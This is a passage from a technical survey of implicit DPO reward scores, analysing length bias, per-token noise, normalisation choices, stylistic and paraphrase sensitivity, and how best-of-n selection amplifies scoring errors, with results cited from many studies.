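Here qₜ is the part that reflects what raters would prefer, b is a constant bias, and εₜ is noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Over n tokens, the bias adds nb nats. If the noise is independent across tokens, the variances add, so the total noise has standard deviation σ√n.

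### Bias and noise in the sum

Suppose two responses to the same prompt have 200 and 400 tokens, with b = 0.01 and σ = 0.5. This σ could come from an error of 3.4 nats in a random direction on one token in 46, with no error on the rest.

| | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in the sum (nats) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Noise in the sum | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| Bias in the mean (nats per token) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
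| Noise in the mean | 0.035 | 0.025 |

The longer response gains 2 nats from bias. The noise in the difference between the two sums has a standard deviation of √(50 + 100), or about 12.2 nats. Suppose one response deserves a score 3 nats higher than the other. If the noise is normally distributed, the pair of models would rank the responses correctly only about 60 per cent of the time without the bias. With the bias, it ranks them correctly 66 per cent of the time if the longer response is better and 53 per cent if the shorter one is.

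In a single comparison the noise matters far more than the bias, but over many comparisons the bias matters more. If a pair labels 10,000 such comparisons for a preference dataset, the noise in the average difference shrinks to 0.12 nats, while the bias stays at 2. Even if the two responses are always equally good, the longer one gets the "chosen" label about 56 per cent of the time, and a larger model trained on those labels can learn the pattern.

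Independence is the favourable case. If every two tokens in a response have noise with a correlation of ρ, the variance of the sum is

nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Even a ρ of 0.01 raises the noise from 7.1 to 12.2 nats at 200 tokens and from 10 to 22.3 nats at 400, and the chance of a correct ranking falls to 55 per cent. Such a correlation arises when a whole response is of a type that tuning happened to shift, like the legal analysis in the earlier example. For long responses, the noise then grows almost in proportion to n and behaves like a second bias that differs between responses. Two responses to the same prompt may share part of this noise, but the shared part cancels completely only if the responses are the same length.

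The bias b can also be negative, in which case the sum favours short responses. The sign of b depends largely on where the text comes from. By the same reasoning as for the average score, the sum tends to rise with length for text from the tuned model and fall for text from the untuned model. It can do either for text from a third model, so a pair that overrates one generator's long answers may underrate another's.

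### Dividing by length

The obvious fix is to divide the score by the number of tokens. This turns a total bias of nb into a constant b, which cancels when scores are compared. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, does this during preference training. It replaces the sum in the DPO loss with the mean, on the grounds that the margin otherwise grows with the number of tokens and partly reflects length instead of quality. It uses β = 5, which is equivalent to multiplying the sum by 0.025 for a 200-token response. The mean is the natural score for a pair trained this way.

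Most ready-made pairs come from standard DPO, where the theory equates the reward with the sum of the per-token scores. Dividing that sum by the number of tokens can reverse a correct ranking. For example, a 200-token response with a true score of 6 nats has a mean of 0.03, while a 400-token response with a true score of 8 nats has a mean of 0.02. The second response has the higher reward, but the first ranks higher by mean, even with no error in the probabilities.

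Taking the mean doesn't remove the noise either. The mean has a standard deviation of 0.035 nats per token at 200 tokens and 0.025 at 400. The difference between the two means has a standard deviation of 0.043, so if two texts of these lengths really differ in quality by 0.01 nats per token, the mean ranks them correctly only about 59 per cent of the time.

Taking the mean also reverses how noise depends on length, so longer responses now have less noisy scores. Two equally good responses still each win half the time, but the difference in noise matters when selecting the highest score among many. Suppose there are ten responses of 200 tokens and ten of 400, all equally good and scored without bias. The highest of ten normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest sum averages 10.9 nats among the short responses and 15.4 among the long ones. The highest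 per-token mean averages 0.054 among the short responses and 0.038 among the long ones. Picking the maximum therefore favours long responses under the sum and short ones under the mean.

Dividing by √n would give every response noise of the same size, σ. But it would leave a bias of b√n, and nothing in the derivation of the reward supports dividing by √n. A designer who knew b could remove the bias by subtracting nb first, though the choice of divisor would still determine how much a long response's additional content counts.

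### Stopping and padding

A constant b spreads the effect of length evenly over the tokens, but real length preferences can be concentrated at a few of them. Suppose that at the end of a paragraph the tuned model gives the end-of-text marker a probability of 0.3, and the untuned model gives it 0.6. A response that stops there loses 0.69 nats, while one that continues gains ln(0.7/0.4), or 0.56 nats, if the two models agree about how it would continue. A response that passes ten such points gains 5.6 nats by not stopping, regardless of its content.

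The end-of-response marker can distort the score if the untuned model never saw it in training. The untuned model may then give the marker a probability of 10⁻⁵ where the tuned model gives 0.5, which adds 10.8 nats to the score of every finished response. In the sum, this bonus cancels between two finished responses, but a response cut off at the length limit doesn't receive it and is at a severe disadvantage. In the mean, the bonus doesn't cancel even between finished responses if their lengths differ, because it is worth 0.054 nats per token at 200 tokens and 0.027 at 400. Scoring the marker separately or leaving it out avoids these problems, but if it is left out, the score no longer reflects whether the response ended at a sensible place.

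Padding by repetition, by contrast, adds tokens whose log-ratios are close to zero, because once a paragraph has appeared in full, both small models assign high probability to its second appearance. These small log-ratios can still add up. If the tuned model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.99 and the untuned model gives it 0.98, a repeated passage of 200 tokens adds about 2 nats to the sum. If the probabilities are swapped, the same passage subtracts about 2 nats.

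When responses are ranked by mean score per token, padding can change the ranking even if its log-ratios are all zero. Such padding lowers positive means and raises negative ones. For example, adding 200 tokens of it to a 200-token response lowers the mean from 0.02 to 0.01 if the response's total score is +4, but raises it from −0.02 to −0.01 if the total is −4.

### Measured effects

Park, Rafailov and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They tuned Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two sets of human comparisons. In the first, dialogues from Anthropic, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In the second, summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Despite these small differences, the tuned models wrote answers about twice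 as long on average as those in the data.

Park and colleagues then found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the preference data. On answers the tuned model had written, however, a straight-line fit on length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variance in reward, a correlation of roughly 0.55 to 0.68. A developer who checked the pair only on its own preference data would have missed this effect.

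They attribute the length effect to exploitation of the reward outside its training distribution, but some of it follows from arithmetic. They scored the tuned model's own text, for which the sum tends to rise with length even if the model isn't biased toward long answers. The same applies to a result in *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to judge their own solutions. Yang and colleagues took 32 solutions that Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B had written to one problem from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and tracked the log-ratio between that model and Qwen2.5-7B-Base token by token. All 32 curves rose with the number of tokens, whether the solution was correct or wrong, and longer solutions tended to finish higher. Since wrong solutions are usually longer than correct ones in such tasks, they conclude that the summed score is unreliable for choosing between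 them.

A small sample is one problem, but the two experiments show that the sum can follow length closely when a pair scores text from its own tuned member. Park and colleagues' preference data also included text from a third model, since the Anthropic dialogues are conversations with a different assistant. The reward hardly followed length there, but the pair had been tuned on answers of that kind. Neither experiment tested a pair on text from a stronger generator that was outside the pair's tuning data, where the slope could be positive, close to zero or negative.

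The sum may also encourage length during tuning. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO depends on length, separately from any bias in the raters' choices. A chosen response with many more tokens than the rejected one tends to produce a larger margin because it contributes more terms, while a good short one produces a smaller margin. To show this, they built two sets of 27,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. Splitting the comparisons this way doesn't hold quality fixed, though, since a preference for long answers may be justified on some prompts and not on others.

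Search can amplify the tendency. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes an experiment on Reddit summaries in which a fixed DPO model's responses became much longer once beam search kept more than five candidates at a time.

There is also evidence that removing length can do harm. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used a pair of Llama-3 models to choose training examples. They computed the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, kept the 10 per cent of comparisons with the smallest values, and trained a separate explicit reward model on them. They compared several selection rules on Skywork, a dataset of 77,000 comparisons, and measured the resulting models' accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models:

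| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Smallest gaps between sums | 75.9 |
| Smallest gaps between means | 74.2 |
| Longest responses | 73.0 |
| Random | 71.9 |
| All comparisons | 78.1 |

All rows but the last use 10 per cent of the data. Dividing the sums by length lowered accuracy in each of the benchmark's four categories. Selecting the longest responses gave about a quarter of the gain over random selection that selecting by the sums gave, so the sums reflected more than length. Responses selected by the sums were still longer than average, at 2,198 tokens against 2,057 in the full dataset.

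Qi and colleagues suggest that longer responses carry more reward signal. But their task was to find useful training examples, not good answers, and a mislabelled or borderline comparison may also have a small gap. The result is evidence against treating the mean as a safe default, but it does little to show which version ranks a strong generator's answers better.

### Penalties and regressions

Instead of dividing by length, one can subtract a multiple of it. Park and colleagues do this during training. They add a penalty of α per token to the objective from which DPO derives its loss, and for the optimal tuned model the formula becomes

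β s(x, y) = r(x, y) − α|y| − β log Z(x)

where |y| is the number of tokens. A pair trained this way already has the penalty in its score, and whoever subtracts another one penalises length twice.

The penalty worked well for generation. Models tuned with it produced answers closer in length to those of the untuned model. Park and colleagues compared these models with standard DPO models of the same average length, and GPT-4, as the judge, gave the penalised models win rates up to nearly 20 per cent higher on dialogue and 15 per cent higher on summaries. The penalty was less successful at correcting the score. Length explained 30 to 46 per cent of variance on the tuned models' own text, and that range covers the models trained with the penalty. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a related method that separates a preference for verbosity from other preferences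 in the likelihood. It reportedly shortened outputs by 10 to 40 per cent while improving performance.

For a ready-made pair, the correction has to come after training. The usual way is to fit a straight line to the scores as a function of length and keep what is left over:

corrected score = s(x, y) − b̂|y|

where b̂ is the fitted slope. This assumes that the effect of length is linear and that quality does not itself vary with length. If longer answers are truly better by 0.01 nats per token because they cover more of the question, and the bias is another 0.01, the fitted slope is 0.02. The correction then takes 4 nats from the 400-token response relative to the 200-token one, and 2 of those nats were deserved. Scores and lengths alone cannot separate the two halves. With a gold score for some of the responses, such as human ratings, one can fit the slope on length among responses of equal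 quality instead.

Estimating the slope also takes a lot of data. Suppose a prompt has 16 candidates with lengths spread evenly between 200 and 400 tokens, and σ is again 0.5. The standard error of the slope is then about 0.04 nats per token, four times the bias that the slope is meant to correct. Reducing the error to 0.002 takes at least 5,600 responses, pooled across many prompts with a separate baseline for each. Pooling assumes that the slope is the same for all those prompts, which is doubtful if they mix code, essays and short factual questions.

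Researchers working on other kinds of reward model have gone beyond a linear correction for length. *CoLD* (2025) deals with process reward models, which score individual steps of a mathematical solution. It subtracts a penalty proportional to length and also trains a small network to estimate how much of a score is due to verbose habits such as redundant phrasing. It keeps the penalty because the network can be unstable on unusually long steps. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an explicit reward model with two output layers, one trained to correlate with length and the other trained to be uncorrelated with it. The second layer's correlation with length fell to nearly zero, and it kept most of its accuracy on preferences.

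How much of the quality signal a length correction removes depends on how length affected the model's scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five explicit reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, before and after an intervention to remove the effect of length. One condition used correct solutions rewritten to at least two or three times their original length, with the same answer. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the correct solution 81.2 per cent of the time when it was concise and 56.2 per cent when it was verbose, so length counted against the correct solution. The intervention raised the figure for verbose solutions to 75.5 per cent and barely changed the figure for concise ones. Three other recent models also improved on verbose solutions, one of them only slightly.

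The fifth model, based on the older DeBERTa network, had the opposite leaning. It chose correctly 83.7 per cent of the time when the correct solution was verbose, but only 49.5 per cent when it was concise. After the intervention, its accuracy on verbose solutions fell to 46.6 per cent. The earlier accuracy probably reflected little real ability to identify correct solutions, since the model did no better than guessing when they were concise.

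### Equal lengths by design

Comparing only candidates of similar length avoids estimating a slope. At equal lengths, the constant bias cancels, the noise is the same size on both sides, and the sum and the mean give the same ranking. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which labelled preference data with pairs of models, used a looser form of this by applying a length threshold before drawing the rejected response.

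Matching requires enough candidates of each length, and it can't show which length was right. If the 400-token answer is better because it includes a step that the 200-token answer skips, matching never compares the two. Where most good answers are long, matching the rejected responses to them may also leave only the better rejected ones, which makes the comparison harder and less representative. Chunk-level beam search needs almost no extra work to match lengths, since its candidates have the same number of generator tokens at each stage. However, the pair's own token counts may differ slightly between candidates, and candidates that finish early still need separate treatment.

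Lu and colleagues equalise length by randomly drawing as many token positions from the longer response as the shorter one has, and adding up only the log-ratios at those positions. They designed the method for DPO training, where they report improvements of 5 to 12 per cent over the standard loss, but it could also be applied to scoring. Both responses in the worked example would then have a bias of 2 nats and noise of 7.1, whereas neither the sum nor the mean equalises both quantities. However, the method discards half the evidence about the longer response. If that response's advantage lies in a single sentence, the draw will miss about half of the sentence's tokens and give the rest no extra weight to compensate. Averaging over repeated draws would recover the evidence, but it would also turn the score back into a rescaled mean, with the mean's unequal noise.

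Yang and colleagues reduce the score to one term. They train a model so that its log-ratio for a single unused token, measured after the last token of a solution, indicates whether the solution is correct. The untuned model gives that token a probability below e⁻²⁰, but the ratio is still informative because training sets it directly. A single term cannot accumulate errors over hundreds of tokens, though the solution's length may still affect that term. The method requires new training on answers labeled correct or incorrect, so it does not help with a ready-made pair of models.

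### Length-controlled win rates

A separate correction applies when researchers judge the answers that a pair has selected. Many use AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with those of a baseline. The judge tends to prefer longer answers, so a pair that merely picks the longest candidate can appear to improve quality. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a win rate that adjusts for this preference.

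As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the adjustment fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the system and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form, the predicted chance of a win is

σ(system term + instruction term + length term)

where σ( ) is again the S-shaped curve. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. If a system wins 60 per cent of the time on some instruction, the three terms add up to 0.41. If the length term accounts for 0.40 of that, the controlled figure is about 50 per cent.

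According to *RainbowPO*, the length adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. The adjustment can considerably change how a pair is judged. In Xu and colleagues' study, one pair yielded a model whose answers were 50 per cent longer than the starting model's. Its win rate was 44.7 per cent before the adjustment and 30.0 per cent after it.

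The adjustment assumes that the effect of length on the judge's choice can be separated from the effect of quality. If a system's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, the prediction at equal length is an extrapolation. When a longer answer wins because it contains a needed explanation, the adjustment attributes part of that merit to length and removes it. The controlled rate corrects for the judge's preference for length but not for the pair's own bias, so it can show that a pair selects padded answers without improving the pair's selections.

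The length-controlled win rate can also be manipulated. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey length limits, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23 to 29 per cent as the limit varied. The paper argues that many questions have no defined expected length, and proposes stating a limit in the instruction. An answer that exceeds the limit then fails under an explicit rule, and the judge has less room to reward length for its own sake.

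## How style and wording enter the score

Two responses with the same length and content can still get different scores, because preference tuning changes how likely a model is to use particular words and formats. Suppose the tuned model opens an answer with "Great question!" with probability 0.5 and the untuned model with probability 0.05. The phrase adds ln(0.5/0.05), or 2.3 nats, to the score. The combined probability of all other openings falls from 0.95 to 0.5, so a typical one subtracts 0.64 nats. If the two small models assign the same probabilities to everything after the opening, a response with the phrase scores 2.9 nats higher than the same response without it.

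Raters may like the phrase itself, in which case the bonus is justified. In DPO's theory, a gap of 2.9 nats means a reward gap of 2.9β, which predicts that raters would choose the version with the phrase 57 per cent of the time if β = 0.1, but only 51 per cent if β = 0.01. The bonus is an error if the phrase merely accompanied better answers in the preference data. Each comparison labels whole responses, so it doesn't show which tokens led to the preference.

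### The trace that tuning leaves

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the words that tuning affects most. They had a chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token, and checked how the base model, which had no chat training, ranked each token. For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, 77.7 per cent of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2 per cent were among its top three. Across three pairs of seven-billion-parameter models, 5 to 7 per cent of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were words such as "However", "Here" and "To", along with apologies and safety disclaimers, while the words that carried the facts mostly stayed the same.

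The differences were largest in the first few tokens, and *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also found most of the change at the start of responses. This stylistic bonus does not grow with length. Dividing the score by length therefore gives the bonus more weight in short answers, as it does with the end-of-response marker.

The base models in that comparison had not been trained to imitate good answers either. In the usual pair, the untuned model already writes like an assistant, so part of this trace should cancel. Lin and colleagues also examined only text that the chat models themselves wrote.

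Traces of fine-tuning can also appear on other text. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran a base model and its fine-tuned version over general text and recorded the tokens whose logits fine-tuning had raised most at each position. One of their test models had learned false facts about cake baking and Python comments from synthetic documents. Some of the raised tokens were about baking or code, but one group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the training documents' headings. Most of the tokens raised at a given position never appear there, and a log-ratio score registers the change only if the generator uses one of them.

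Different kinds of tuning leave different traces. *The Imitation Game* (2026) compared supervised training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, on mathematics and reasoning. GRPO shifted far fewer tokens, mostly words needed for computation and reasoning. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise cites evidence that DPO can assign its reward to key tokens, even though DPO's training signal covers whole responses. A pair tuned for correct mathematics may therefore have its largest log-ratios on words that are important to the reasoning.

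### Generators with a familiar style

The KL identity shows how the trace affects the average score of a generator. Take two generators that write equally good content but use "Great question!" at different rates. For the choice of opening alone, in nats:

| | Uses the phrase | KL from untuned model | KL from tuned model | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 60% | 1.14 | 0.02 | +1.12 |
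| Generator B | 10% | 0.02 | 0.37 | −0.35 |

Generator A averages about 1.5 nats more because its habits resemble the tuned model's. The divergence for a whole response is the divergence for the opening plus the average divergence for the rest, given the opening, so these amounts add to whatever the content contributes. Real generators differ in many such habits at once.

Explicit reward models have a milder form of this problem. *One Bias After Another* measured how probable responses from 24 language models were under one of ten other models, compared with the rest of the ten. This measure of stylistic likeness correlated with the rewards of all five explicit models in the study. The average strength was only about 0.1, but the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for individual language models. An explicit model may or may not learn such a preference in training, whereas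 the average log-ratio score compares two distances by definition.

### Why a paraphrase may not share the reward

A good judge would give nearly the same score to two responses with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues, whose one-token theorem came up earlier, asked why implicit reward models often do worse at this than explicit ones, even though both can start from the same network and train on the same data with the same loss.

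An explicit reward model turns the prompt and the whole response into a vector h, the hidden representation, and multiplies it by a learned vector u to get the reward. Suppose training changes only u. A step of size η on a comparison between y⁺ and y⁻ then changes the reward of an unseen response ȳ by

η g ⟨h(ȳ), h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The factor g is positive and shrinks as the model learns to rank the comparison correctly. The words of ȳ matter only through h(ȳ), so if the network represents paraphrases with similar vectors, a paraphrase of y⁺ also gains reward.

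For an implicit reward model, suppose again that training changes only the last layer. The change in reward is then a sum over every combination of a token in ȳ and a token in y⁺, minus the same sum for y⁻. Each term is the inner product of the representations of the two prefixes, times a coefficient c, with a common positive factor in front. For token a in ȳ and token b in y⁺,

c = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − p(a in b's place) − p(b in a's place) + overlap

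Here p is the tuned model's probability. The overlap is each token's probability in one place times its probability in the other, summed over the vocabulary.

Suppose the chosen response has "yes" where the paraphrase has "certainly". In both places, the model gives each word a probability of 0.4 and spreads the other 0.2 thinly over the rest of the vocabulary, so the overlap is about 0.32. For "yes" compared with itself, c is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52. For "yes" compared with "certainly", it is −0.48. When the prefixes are similar, training on "yes" therefore raises its reward and lowers that of "certainly". Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of the alternatives, and synonyms are often the most likely alternatives.

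The rejected response can offset this effect. In the one-token setting, every unseen token then has the same net change. In longer responses, the prefixes differ and the cancellation is incomplete, so a paraphrase of a good answer can lose reward and a paraphrase of a bad one can gain it.

Razin and colleagues also prove a more favourable result for explicit models in the one-token setting. Let u* be the shortest vector that separates every chosen training response from its rejected counterpart by a margin of at least one. After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every test comparison that u* ranks correctly, including those made of unseen tokens. The number of comparisons u* ranks correctly depends on the hidden representations, so an explicit model built on a network that represents meaning badly would also fail.

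### Tests on reworded answers

Razin and colleagues first tested the prediction with simple data. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers agreed, in wordings such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". They trained explicit and implicit reward models on 80 prompts, starting from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and tested them on 40 new prompts. Both kinds ranked every pair of answers correctly when the wording was unchanged. When the answers instead read "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models were right only 1.9 per cent of the time.

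An accuracy near zero means that the models consistently scored the wrong answer higher, which is worse than guessing. Part of this may come from a coincidence in the wording. Half of the rejected answers in training began with "My judgement", and all the reworded answers that agreed began with "My response". A model that had learned to avoid "My" as a first word would penalise the answers it should score higher. This still supports the claim that implicit models depend on surface cues, but the near-zero accuracy may depend heavily on these particular sentences.

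The larger experiment used 2,000 general-chat comparisons from UltraFeedback and six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. GPT-4.1 rewrote the test responses with as little overlap in wording as possible, and also translated them into French and Spanish. Other tests covered mathematics and code. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

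| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The explicit models did better on all four versions of the chat data. Paraphrasing lowered the two kinds' scores by almost the same amount, 6.5 and 6.7 points, but the implicit models had a smaller lead over guessing to begin with and lost nearly half of it. Translation lowered their scores by only about 3 points, against 9 to 11 for the explicit models. The table therefore gives only mixed support to the idea that new wording hurts implicit models more. Razin and colleagues reply that even the original test set changes the wording, because its answers resemble those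 in training but use different words.

The evidence was clearer when Razin and colleagues trained on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, a set of mathematical problems with correct and incorrect solutions. The explicit and implicit models both scored 97 per cent on held-out problems from that set. On the mathematics part of RewardBench, the explicit models scored 98.8 per cent and the implicit ones 51.5 per cent. The researchers treat the switch to RewardBench as a change of wording, but its solutions may differ in other ways too.

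A change of subject had a different effect. After training on chat, the explicit models averaged only 62.1 per cent on mathematics and code, about ten points below the implicit ones. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit models again did better on code, scoring 74.0 per cent against 60.4, while both kinds were no better than guessing on chat. Razin and colleagues do not settle on a reason.

Experiments ruled out two other explanations for the gap on chat data. An explicit model kept its advantage over implicit models in wording tests when it averaged the representations of all the tokens in a response instead of using only the last one. An implicit model kept its disadvantage when its score came from the tuned model alone, so subtracting the untuned model's log-probability does not cause the weakness. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment had already weakened a third explanation, that implicit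 models rank badly because they must also learn to generate good answers.

A strong generator changes wording and substance together. The paraphrase test does cover a strong model's wording, because GPT-4.1, which is far stronger than the models being tested, rewrote the responses. But the content was still that of the original UltraFeedback responses, and GPT-4.1 rewrote both responses in each comparison. The tests on mathematics and code use different subjects. None of these tests covers a better argument, in unfamiliar words, on a subject from the preference data, which is the case that matters most for a pair used with a strong generator. The wording alone gives reason to expect lower accuracy, but the experiments do not establish whether the change in substance would raise or lower it.

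### Formatting and tone

Two works from September 2026 describe tests that set style against quality. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that in RM-Bench, a language model rewrites each detailed, Markdown-formatted response as detailed plain text and as a short answer. Pairing every version of the better response with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons. In the three hard ones, the worse response has the more elaborate style. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses these hard comparisons and tests of assertive tone, appeals to authority and sentiment. It also uses a set of human votes that went against the longer or more heavily formatted response. All these tests could be run on a log-ratio pair unchanged.

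*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested log-ratio scores on text from much stronger models. Seven frontier models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 prompts, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model then wrote a more specific prompt that only this response suited. For example, one prompt asked for a definition of armed robbery in precise legal language, and another asked for an explanation for a workshop for teenagers. A judge that always preferred the same style would be right in 50 per cent of the pairwise comparisons and would pick the best of the four responses 25 per cent of the time.

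An eight-billion-parameter implicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family scored 55.4 and 31.1 per cent on these two measures. An explicit model built on the same network scored 62.7 and 39.3 per cent. Zhou and Li also rephrased each prompt twice. The two implicit models in their main comparison ranked the four responses identically under all three phrasings in 56 and 59 per cent of cases. Random rankings would agree in only about one case in 576, so noise cannot explain the low accuracies. The results instead suggest that the models have a fairly stable preference for certain styles and adjust too little to what the prompt asks for. The responses also varied in length, which may account for some of that preference.

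The other studies tested preference models that were explicit or of unspecified type, so they show which cues preference training can reward but do not measure any log-ratio. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures such cues by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. These counts would be easy to compare with a pair's scores.

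A confident tone also affects the score. *One Bias After Another* put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before answers to factual and mathematical questions. All five explicit models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with the phrase. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when only the correct answer had the phrase. Removing one direction from the models' hidden representations greatly reduced this bias, but the paper classes the bias towards particular models' styles as too complex for such a fix. *SteerRM* (2026) found that the features that detect formatting cues are in the early layers of explicit models and carry over from one model to another.

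A reward model can learn to prefer formatting from very little biased data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added comparisons between identical texts with and without formatting, always labelled in favour of the formatted version. Comparisons involving bold text made up 0.7 per cent of the training data, and those involving lists made up 1.4 per cent. The explicit reward model trained on this data preferred bold text 89.0 per cent of the time and lists 92.5 per cent. A pair of small models tuned on the same data would have to fit the same labels, and could do so only through the probabilities it assigns to the formatting tokens and the words around them.

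Word choice can also be a cue. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists a bias towards jargon, such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" instead of "healthy blood pressure", and a bias towards many vague claims over a few specific ones. A strong generator may use technical terms because they are the right ones, so a rule against them would lower the scores of some of its best answers.

### Averaging over paraphrases

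If wording adds noise to the score, one remedy is to rewrite each response several times and average the scores of all the versions. As with noise across tokens, averaging helps less if the errors are correlated. For example, if two responses' scores should differ by 3 nats and the noise from wording has a standard deviation of 5 nats, scoring one version of each ranks them correctly about 66 per cent of the time. Averaging eight versions of each raises this to 88 per cent if the errors are independent, but only to 75 per cent if they have a correlation of 0.3. Some correlation is likely because one model would write all the paraphrases in its own style. If the same model rewrites both responses, any style bonus they share cancels when their scores are compared.

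Averaging scores over paraphrases cannot correct a consistent error. In the experiment with agreeing and disagreeing answers, nearly every reworded comparison came out wrong, so averaging over more of them would only make the wrong ranking more stable. In the UltraFeedback experiment, the implicit models were less accurate on single paraphrases than on the originals, so averaging would have to make up that loss before it improved accuracy. No one seems to have tested the method directly on log-ratio scores.

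There is also a question of what to average. The probability that a model conveys a certain meaning is the sum of its probabilities for all the wordings of that meaning. A score for the meaning itself would be

log(Σ π⋆(y | x) / Σ π_ref(y | x))

with both sums over those wordings. The average log-ratio over wordings drawn from the untuned model can never exceed this score, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. To estimate the score properly, one would need paraphrases in the proportions in which the untuned model would write them. For a sophisticated answer, the untuned model may be unable to write them at all, and paraphrases from a stronger model bring back the unfamiliar wording.

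Rephrasing the prompt takes less work, since the response stays the same. Zhou and Li's results suggest that this could remove some noise, because the implicit models' rankings changed with the phrasing in more than 40 per cent of cases. But any bonus for "Great question!" or a bulleted list would mostly remain, because those are in the response.

### Explicit reward models

An explicit reward model is the most direct replacement for a pair when the task is to rank finished answers. The Tulu comparison and the UltraFeedback results both favour it, and it can score answers without an untuned counterpart.

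The case for an explicit model is weaker outside the training subject, where Razin and colleagues' implicit models did as well or better. Those models were trained on at most 2,000 comparisons, compared with 77,000 in the Skywork dataset, and more training might change the order. An explicit model can also be biased towards bold text, lists and a confident tone, and researchers first found most of these biases in explicit models. The pair has a practical advantage in guided search because its token probabilities score partial responses directly. An explicit model can score them from its intermediate representations, but training on complete answers does not teach it to do so reliably.

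### Two models from one family

Choosing both small models from the same family removes a different source of error. If the tuned model came from one family and the untuned model from another, the score would mix the effect of preference tuning with every other difference between the two models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) shows that differences in log-probability between Llama and Gemma models act as an implicit reward, which has the same value biases as reward models built on the two families.

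Within a family, the untuned model should be the one from which preference tuning started. Using the original base model π_base instead adds a second term:

log(π⋆/π_base) = log(π⋆/π_ref) + log(π_ref/π_base)

The added term measures how much more a response resembles the answers that the model learned to imitate before preference tuning. It would raise the scores of responses that use many of the openings and transitions that Lin and colleagues found. A matched pair avoids this term, but the style learned in preference tuning still affects the ratio, because that tuning is the difference between the two models.

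## What best-of-n sampling and search do to the errors

When a pair scores one response, an error is as likely to help the response as to hurt it. In best-of-n sampling, a response with a lucky error has a better chance of winning, so errors no longer average out. Each candidate's score is a sum:

score = q + e

Here q is the score that the response deserves, and e is the part of the error that differs between candidates for the same prompt. An error that all the candidates share doesn't change their ranking, so e excludes it.

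### How much quality selection gains

Suppose q and e are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations s and t. (Here s is a spread, not the score s(x, y).) The scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²). Let mₙ be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, so the highest score averages mₙ√(s² + t²). Quality on average makes up a fraction s²/(s² + t²) of any score, and multiplying the two gives the winner's expected quality:

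gain = mₙ · s² / √(s² + t²)

The rest of the winner's score, which averages mₙ · t² / √(s² + t²), is error.

With 16 candidates, mₙ is 1.77, so if the deserved scores have a standard deviation s of 1, choosing by a perfect score would gain 1.77 on average. If the scoring errors have a standard deviation t of 1, the gain falls to 1.25. At t = 3 it falls to 0.56, the winner's score is too high by an average of 5.0, and gaining 1.25 would take about 15,000 candidates. In the earlier length example, the noise in the score of a 200-token response had a standard deviation of 7.1 nats. If the scores that such responses deserve have a standard deviation of 3 nats, choosing the best of 16 gains an average of 2.1 nats out of a possible 5.3, and the winner's score is on average 11.5 nats too high.

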